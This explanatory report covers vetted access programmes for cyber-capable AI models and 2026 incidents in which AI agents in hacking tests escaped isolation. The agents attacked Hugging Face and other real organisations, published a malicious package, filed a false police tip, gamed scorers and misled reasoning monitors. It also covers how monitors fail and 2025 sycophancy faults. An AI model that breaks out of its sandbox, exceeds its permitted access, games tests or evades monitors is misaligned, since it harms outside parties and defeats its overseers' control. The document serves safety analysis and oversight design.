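A professional security tester and an attacker send much the same requests, so a filter that stops one usually stops the other. Vetted access lifts some of the blocks for users the provider has checked. Anthropic and OpenAI offer their strongest cyber models this way. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that Google's similar Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

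### Project Glasswing

Since April 2026, Anthropic has shared Claude Mythos Preview with selected defenders through Project Glasswing. At launch, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

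By early June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not list.

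*Section 3*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, explains that the classifiers could still flag a partner's exchange but did not block it, because only trusted defenders had the model. Safety therefore depended on Anthropic choosing the right partners and noticing if one of them misused the model. Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview in June, and after the export order Anthropic restored it first to a set of US organisations.

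Anthropic has also made some of the model's abilities available to customers without giving them direct access to it. The company announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that businesses on its Enterprise plans could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, a product that looks for flaws and suggests patches. A customer who can only order a scan has fewer ways to misuse the model, although scanning somebody else's code could still reveal flaws to exploit.

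### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners, but any security professional on a paid plan can apply to its Cyber Verification Program. The programme first covered only Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. An early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, said organisations with zero data retention were not eligible. In October 2026, Anthropic added Mythos models and divided the programme into the three tiers described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. A "red team" is a group that attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to test its defences.

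| Tier | Main work allowed | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

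Individual applicants show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Purpose is harder to check than identity, so Anthropic looks for evidence that an applicant already does the kind of work they want access for. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can cite a recent public credit for discovering a flaw, or a professional accreditation. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent client reference or redacted report.

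The US government helps review every new applicant for Specialized Access. Glasswing members move into that tier without a new review for the models they already use. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for rejecting organisations, including the risk that someone could force them to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious with applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

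Approval loosens only the cyber filters. Every tier still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approved users may still run into false alarms, and they must accept data retention, although those who already have an exemption can keep it for internal work.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An approved organisation may not use its access to serve its own customers unless it gets separate permission for each service. If an organisation using the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers, exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces automatically lose access until it removes the extra users.

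### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI announced its own programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* on 5 February 2026. The programme is now part of Daybreak, the company's range of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as reviewing code or investigating a break-in. Daybreak Red covers simulated attacks and advanced research on security flaws.

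Individuals can apply only for Blue, and must be at least 18. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants go through a government ID check and a "know your customer" check, the kind banks run on new clients. For a business, an administrator must apply. OpenAI asks what work the applicant wants to do and considers how much the applicant could strengthen the security field.

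Classifiers around a model can block a request, and the model's training can also lead it to refuse. When OpenAI introduced the tiers in August, Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers, and Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. The company then measured how often each model completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

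| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These figures come from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Removing the classifiers made almost no difference in this test because Sol refused most of the requests even without them. The test does not show how much Blue helps with the everyday defensive work it is meant for.

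In one of OpenAI's examples, the user requests a tool that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber provided it. A security tester could use the tool to show a client what a thief might take, but a thief could also use it unmodified. For a model that provides such tools, safety depends much more on who has access than on which requests the model refuses.

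OpenAI is stricter with its newest models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Even Red customers need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November. Shao reports that researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. OpenAI says 588 of those flaws were previously unknown.

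OpenAI's contract for business customers limits them to approved defensive uses and forbids them to share their credentials. They must immediately report any suspected unauthorised use. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund. If a breach of the terms involving a customer's credentials causes harm, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims, and the usual limits on liability do not apply. The reporting duty is sensible because the customer may be the first to notice a theft, but unlimited liability could tempt a customer not to report one.

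Individuals can lose access without misusing anything. Anyone who no longer has a qualifying hardware security key on the account has to verify their identity again and reapply. OpenAI also removed access from some Blue users after it corrected a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee approval.

### Principles borrowed from computer security

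Companies had to control access to payroll records and live servers long before they had AI models to protect. Under the principle of least privilege, each person gets only the access their work requires. Strong authentication makes it hard to log in as somebody else. Separation of duties means that no one can complete a risky action alone. Expiring credentials limit how long a stolen key is useful, and audit logs let investigators reconstruct who did what.

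| Principle | Cyber Verification Program | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Three tiers; user limits in the upper two; access by role or workspace | Two tiers; access by role or project; off by default |
| Strong authentication | Phishing-resistant login in the upper tiers, and in Defense Access from 15 December | Hardware security key for individuals; organisations have separate requirements |
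| Separation of duties | Anthropic approves the organisation, whose administrator usually assigns users | OpenAI approves the organisation, whose owner enables users and projects |
| Expiring credentials | Keys for Defense Access last at most seven days, and stop working on 15 December | GPT-6 Cyber's programming interface requires approved internet addresses, which limits a stolen key in another way |
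| Audit logs | Data retention and human review of flags, with some exemptions | Monitoring; projects with zero data retention need Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber |

Project Glasswing applied least privilege mainly by limiting which partners got access. Classifiers did not block requests to Mythos Preview, so a partner that needed the model only to check its own code could also ask it for an attack on someone else's code.

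The seven-day limit on keys would have helped in one case from Anthropic's threat reports, in which criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks. They could have used it for a week at most, and for 3.5 days on average if they were equally likely to steal it at any point in its life, before having to steal another. Anthropic is replacing long-lived keys with a system in which a program proves where it is running and receives a short-lived pass.

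Least privilege also depends on the customer's plan. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that access in Claude Console applies only to the workspaces an administrator selects. But on a Team plan, approval covers every user, including people who never do security work.

Separation of duties is the weakest of the five. Two organisations take part in granting access, but an approved user can then ask for an exploit without anyone else's consent. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This adds a second check if the customer carries it out, but Anthropic mostly has to rely on the customer's word. Applicants for the upper tiers likewise only have to attest to background checks on their staff.

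### A way in through a contractor

In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the press reported that unauthorised people had accessed the model through a contractor's computing environment. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating.

A route like this avoids most of the defences described in earlier sections. The intruders don't need to break into the provider's systems, and they don't need a jailbreak if the model's classifiers block nothing. As with a stolen key, checks on the account help little. Vetting shows that an organisation is honest, but it gives much less assurance about the employees, suppliers and computers that can reach its account.

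The risk grows with the number of partners, because admitting more defenders almost always creates more places from which access can leak. If each partner had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 39% with 50 partners and about 87% with 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after its June expansion. The 1% is only an illustration, and partners that share a contractor are not independent.

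Anthropic's October rules for the upper tiers address much of this. They require company accounts, devices that the organisation controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic. Only members of the team named in the application may have access, and an outside testing firm must submit its own application. Defense Access also includes Mythos models but does not require company devices or background checks, so its tighter cyber filters have to compensate.

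### The defenders whom the models refused

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, investigated an attack by AI agents that were supposed to be taking a test. Its responders asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused, so the responders used an open-weight model instead.

Anyone who investigates an attack has to work with the attacker's material, and may need a model to explain what a malicious script does or whether a stolen password would have opened another system. A classifier can recognise the script as dangerous, but it cannot reliably determine whether the person asking is the victim. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

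Vetted access helps during an attack only if the organisation already has it. The identity check takes two days, which is a long time during an attack, and Red Team Access takes weeks. Organisations should therefore apply before they need help. A provider could offer an emergency route, but attackers would also use it by claiming to be victims.

Many defenders will also find the requirements hard to meet. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing includes about 200, less than 0.2% of that number. The Cyber Verification Program can reach many more, but a small hospital may not have anyone to manage the access controls or fix the flaws a model finds.

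The benefit can be large for those who get access. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models had not solved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI published this comment in its launch post, so it probably describes one of the better results, but it gives some idea of what defenders without access are missing.

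### How long restrictions can help

The model that helped Hugging Face's responders would have been just as available to their attackers. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computers, its maker cannot monitor their requests or revoke their access. If the maker discovers a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but it cannot replace the copies people already have. Users can also retrain their copies to remove refusals. A company that hosts the model for others can monitor its own customers, but they can leave and run the model themselves.

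The best open-weight models are now some months behind the best closed ones. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 at the earliest) and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, calls the present a "defender's window", a limited period to strengthen defences before advanced cyberattack capabilities become widely available.

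The time defenders have to spare depends on how they use that window:

time to spare = lag of open-weight models − time to give defenders access − time to find, fix and install

If open-weight models lag by nine months, vetting takes two months and repairs take five, defenders finish two months before attackers get a comparable model. If repairs take eight months, defenders finish a month after attackers get one. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching flaws is now the main bottleneck, so a model that finds more flaws will not help much unless repairs also speed up.

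The calculation applies to each ability separately. Once an open-weight model can perform a task, blocking that task in a closed model does little to stop a skilled attacker but still hinders honest users. It can also make the attacker harder to find, because an attacker who switches to an open-weight model no longer sends requests that the closed model's provider can see. A block may still stop people who lack the skill or hardware to run a large model. Providers therefore have good reason to keep restricting what only their newest models can do, and to relax the limits on older abilities as open-weight models catch up. OpenAI is already working to extend reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra, its September model, to Daybreak Blue.

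## AI agents that attacked real systems during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was running its agents through ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with each other, but they got around this isolation and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for a way to pass the test. Hugging Face's responders turned to an open-weight model after commercial models refused to help.

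Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. METR, an independent evaluator that studied the agents' records, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. No customer took part, so only OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning or switch them off.

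### Eight weeks of warnings

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first warning came around 26 May, when an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Two weeks earlier, agents had begun leaving each other notes in an internal store of software packages, asking for files they needed for their tasks but could not reach.

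On 27 June a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network for ways in. On-call staff traced the scan to the ExploitGym test. They also saw that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The run continued, and late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the package store and took it offline. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, revoked the login the agents had shared and blocked the flaws it knew about. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July (UTC).

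The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, contacted the FBI and announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attackers had taken its data.

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package store. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved on an outside service. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up, and the two companies realised they were probably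 investigating the same attack. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

Stopping the research model altogether took longer. OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but it found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

### Why the warnings stayed separate

Each warning reached OpenAI as a different kind of problem. In May it was odd behaviour by a model in training, in June a network scan, and in July an outage followed by a compromised server. Each also had a local remedy. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. Its on-call responders had identified the board on 27 June, so the company had the information, but not in the right place. (Staff at the trading firm Knight Capital also ignored alerts before its losses in 2012.)

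The alerts were easier to dismiss because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, whereas a network scan from a computer in the accounts department is strong evidence of an intruder. The alarming part was that the agents were attacking systems outside the exercise, which a tool that detects scanning cannot distinguish from systems inside it. OpenAI accepts that such behaviour did not fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

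The July repair also addressed only the software flaws, not the agents' behaviour. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for probing its surroundings and improvising ways to communicate. Fixing one flaw therefore did little to stop the model, which had learned to look for others.

Another warning required no monitor. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and the test's creators had said that some might be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI had removed them, most of the agents on the board would have had much less reason to cheat.

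OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions online. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The difference affects what a monitor should look for, because one trained to detect stolen answers could miss agents that are studying the scorer.

### The 30-minute rule

Before the incident, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitoring mainly on its staff's coding agents and less on training and tests. It now aims to monitor all work in which a model has access to tools. The monitor checks the model's reasoning, tool calls and sequence of actions for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around safeguards.

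When the monitor finds something, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page them at any hour, and whoever answers can end the test. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded.

Under this rule, the on-call staff would need a reason to let the run continue, instead of a reason to stop it, as in June. They could not have dismissed the 27 June alert as false, because they had already confirmed what the agents were doing. The rule is also easy to follow in a laboratory, where a mistaken pause only delays an experiment, while in a public product it would interrupt customers.

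### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says that if its current monitor had been running at the time, it would have paged the security team "more than a day before" the agents breached Hugging Face.

The timetable makes this plausible. Agents reached the internet 76 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems, so the monitor could have taken two days to notice and still met the claim. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. One that found the message board reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", according to METR, and more than 50 agents joined within a few hours. Suppose the monitor had only a 5% chance of catching each of those 50. The chance of catching at least one would be:

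1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

This assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. If all the agents gave the same convincing excuse, it might miss all of them.

However, OpenAI expanded the monitor after the incident, and says it used hindsight to get better at finding this kind of behaviour when reviewing old runs. A monitor will usually do better on the case that shaped it than on the next one. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate, and its claim would be equally true of a monitor that paged staff about every ExploitGym run. METR says the test involved tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 runs were harmless and the false-positive rate was 1%, staff would receive 200 false pages and would soon learn to dismiss the alerts.

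METR's investigation does not settle the matter because its terms excluded checking the claims in OpenAI's report. A better test would be to freeze the monitor, run it on other companies' incidents that its builders had not studied, and publish how often it flagged ordinary work.

Even if the claim is correct, it is about paging staff, not deciding to stop. OpenAI received an accurate alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but had no rule requiring anyone to act on it. The 30-minute rule is therefore probably a bigger improvement than the monitor.

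### The safeguards that customers have

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its cyber classifiers because they would have blocked the attacks the test was meant to measure. After the incident, OpenAI checked the safeguards in its products and found that the classifiers would have flagged the agents' answers as unsafe.

OpenAI also repeated the test with the software and standing instructions that surround the model in Codex, and found that the models attacked systems outside the exercise less than 1% as often as before. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI does not give the original rate. If the models had originally attacked such systems in half of 10,000 runs, they would still do so in up to 50. In July, a discovery by one agent could reach hundreds of others through the message board, so even a few such runs could have been enough.

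The third safeguard is a reviewer model in Codex's "auto-review" mode. When the agent attempts a tool call that needs extra permission, the reviewer examines the call before it runs and can block it or ask the user to confirm it. Unlike OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions, the reviewer can act before any damage is done. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI tested.

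A reviewer that examines only calls needing extra permission might still have missed the start of the incident, because the agents wrote their first messages with the ordinary permissions they had for installing software. It would have been more useful later, when the agents began taking control of other systems.

OpenAI emphasises that the models lacked these protections in July. No company can measure hacking ability while blocking all hacking, which is a good reason for the classifiers to be missing. It is a weaker reason for the reviewer to be missing, because a reviewer could in principle let an agent attack its assigned target and block attacks on anything else.

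### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August.

An outside company, Irregular, built the test environments. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

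| Model | What it did | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic found the record about seven months later |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | The model recognised that the company was real but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public store of Python software; 15 real systems ran it | PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour |
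| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that the company was real and stopped |

Anthropic did not notice any of this at the time, and neither did the first two affected organisations it managed to reach. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It watched some high-risk tests live, but usually it only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards.

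Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, serious events. Six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, contained one of the first three incidents. If a company reviews a random 1% of its runs, it has about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six. Reviewing 10% raises the chance to 47%. Two of the three incidents occurred in a single run each, so the chance of sampling each one equals the share of runs reviewed.

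Anthropic's first full search was also incomplete. To work quickly, Anthropic had an AI agent look for relevant records, and the agent missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records, as its later assessment explains. A simple first stage checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million records (1.9%) to Claude to examine more closely. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

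The result is reassuring but not conclusive. A search that detected only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four known ones. The search's designers also knew what those four looked like.

Anthropic has since built a classifier that monitors test runs in real time. When an agent aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's new system mostly leaves the decision to intervene to the person it pages. Anthropic's approach is faster, and the main downside of a false alarm is a lost test run.

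The company has also asked its outside testers to cut off the internet by default, check that it is off before every test and make sure each task is solvable. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. A false claim had given Claude a reason to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a cyber test, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access as standard.

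### A false tip to the police

The next disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), describes four kinds of much more ordinary actions. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier incidents.

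In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site's records show that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police first heard about the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted.

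Only the spam filter protected the investigation during those 81 days. Outsiders also provided the first effective defence in the more serious cases, when PyPI removed the malicious package and Hugging Face detected the agents in its systems. A developer that relies on outsiders for defence will learn of its mistakes only when they are watching closely.

A monitor for hacking would probably have missed the tip, because the page was open to the public and web agents fill in forms all the time. To detect the problem, a monitor would have needed information showing that the task was only an exercise and that the form would reach a real police force. Anthropic's monitoring may also not have covered the agent. In August the company extended it to most internal use of its "frontier" agents, a term that may not include a small model such as Haiku.

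Anthropic says it is changing its training so that Claude is more likely to stop when it meets a restriction. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access is more dependable than a monitor, because an agent cannot submit a form to a website it cannot reach. But it makes the tests less realistic, because many customers' agents have web access.

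### What monitors miss

A monitor's correct alerts can have no effect if people dismiss them. This happened at OpenAI during a test and at Anthropic during training. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find training tasks that reward a model for cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false positives, so the flawed tasks stayed in use longer.

To test the effect of such tasks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cyber simulations. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag during training, that mistake may therefore contribute to behaviour that another monitor has to catch later.

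Chain-of-thought monitoring can also become less reliable if a model's reward in training depends on its reasoning text, because the model can increase its reward either by behaving better or by leaving the bad parts out of the text. Developers therefore try not to train on the reasoning. Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to do so. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month to rebuild the system. When it later added a live classifier to training, it had to modify the design so that the model would not learn to evade the classifier.

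A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor when the model has had no such training. During its attack, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic initially largely accepted this and described the July incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that judgement in September. When researchers reran the model from points in the record and made it clearer that the internet was real, its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

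Anthropic then tested its monitors on the incidents. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event missed Mythos 5's attack because, based on that reasoning, it classed the environment as simulated. These results share the hindsight problem of OpenAI's claim, but the miss is informative because Anthropic would have preferred a better result.

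One possible remedy is a monitor that doesn't read the model's reasoning. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls from the attack, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. But Pramod and colleagues found that context helps detect attacks split over several requests. It therefore makes sense to use two monitors, one that reads everything and one that sees only the actions and their results.

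Test results are harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might wrongly conclude that it is simulated too, as Mythos 5 did. The test can't show which they would do, and results for monitors tested on the same simulated runs are uncertain for the same reason.

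*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compares language models that serve as monitors. Its roughly 3,000 examples cover question answering, coding and reasoning, and pair misbehaviour with harmless counterparts so that a monitor cannot score well by reacting to the topic alone. It measures the miss rate (the share of misbehaviour a monitor fails to flag) and the false-positive rate. Reliability varied widely across the 22 models tested, with a consistent trade-off between misses and false positives.

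Suppose a monitor missed only 10% of misbehaviour and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless examples. If harmful runs were as rare as in Anthropic's first review, only about 1 in 1,300 of its flags would be correct.

### What outsiders need to know

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe their monitors in words such as "most" and "reliably". Four numbers would let outsiders judge them better.

| Measure | Question | Evidence so far |
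|---|---|---|
| Coverage | What share of the runs in which a model has tools does the monitor check? | OpenAI's goal is all of them; Anthropic says it covers most internal use of frontier agents |
| Detection rate on test cases | What share of known or planted cases does it flag? | One of Anthropic's reasoning monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |
| Share escalated | What share of runs goes to a closer check or a person? | 1.9% went to a closer check in Anthropic's search of old records |
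| Delay | How long does it take to raise an alert, and then to stop the agent? | On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours from the alert to begin stopping the runs |

A company should publish all four together, because each is easy to improve by making another worse. A monitor can reach a detection rate of 100% by flagging everything, which would show up as a high share escalated. It can also escalate very little by checking very little, which would show up as low coverage. People who did not build the monitor should supply the test cases. The outside evaluators who now work inside both companies could do this.

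The numbers also show where a system is failing. If the factors are independent, then:

share of harmful runs stopped in time = coverage × detection rate × share of alerts acted on in time

A company that monitors 90% of harmful runs, detects 80% of those and acts in time on half the alerts would stop 36% of harmful runs. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase this to 45%, while acting on every alert in time would increase it to 72%. OpenAI did not act on a correct alert it had on 27 June.

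The acceptable delay depends on how fast the agents can do damage. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one server to controlling parts of several machine clusters in less than 13 hours. OpenAI's targets allow 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 for them to rule out a real problem, which would leave most of those 13 hours to stop the attack. The package that Mythos 5 published was online for only about an hour, and 15 systems ran it in that time.

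## Two faulty chatbot releases in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That August, faults in the software that runs Claude began to make some of its answers worse. Neither case involved an attacker, and a monitor for hacking or unauthorised actions would have found nothing wrong with the GPT-4o update. Both companies' tests missed problems that users noticed.

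### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

Researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning that a model gives answers that win people's approval at the expense of good ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This could do harm because many people were by then asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

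OpenAI trains such an update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals, each with its own weight, measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

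Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, and the model learns to flatter.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the combined update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which the company gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But no test before launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The checks that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so they covered little of what NIST calls functionality and human factors.

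Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The company gave more weight to the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to produce answers that users liked. The test therefore shared the bias it needed to detect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy hearing that a bad plan is brilliant and regret it only a month later, after the test has ended.

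OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

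The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. By the time it explained the rollback, the fault was already a big story, and several journalists had contacted the blogger Willison (2025) about it.

A rollback also restores only the previous version. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affects the whole industry and that removing it fully would probably require substantial changes to how companies train their models.

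### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

Users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, describes three overlapping faults, none of them in the trained models.

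The first bug wrongly sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across the servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour two days later. Once a user's request went to a wrong server, their next ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

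The second fault was a wrong setting on some of the servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally made the model give a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer. As a result, an English reply might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious error.

The third fault also affected how Claude chose tokens. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random from the likely ones. To find the likely tokens quickly, Anthropic used an approximate method. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, sometimes made this method leave out the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until August 2025, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

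| Fault | Models | Began | Repaired | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September | 0.8%, rising to 16% in the worst hour |
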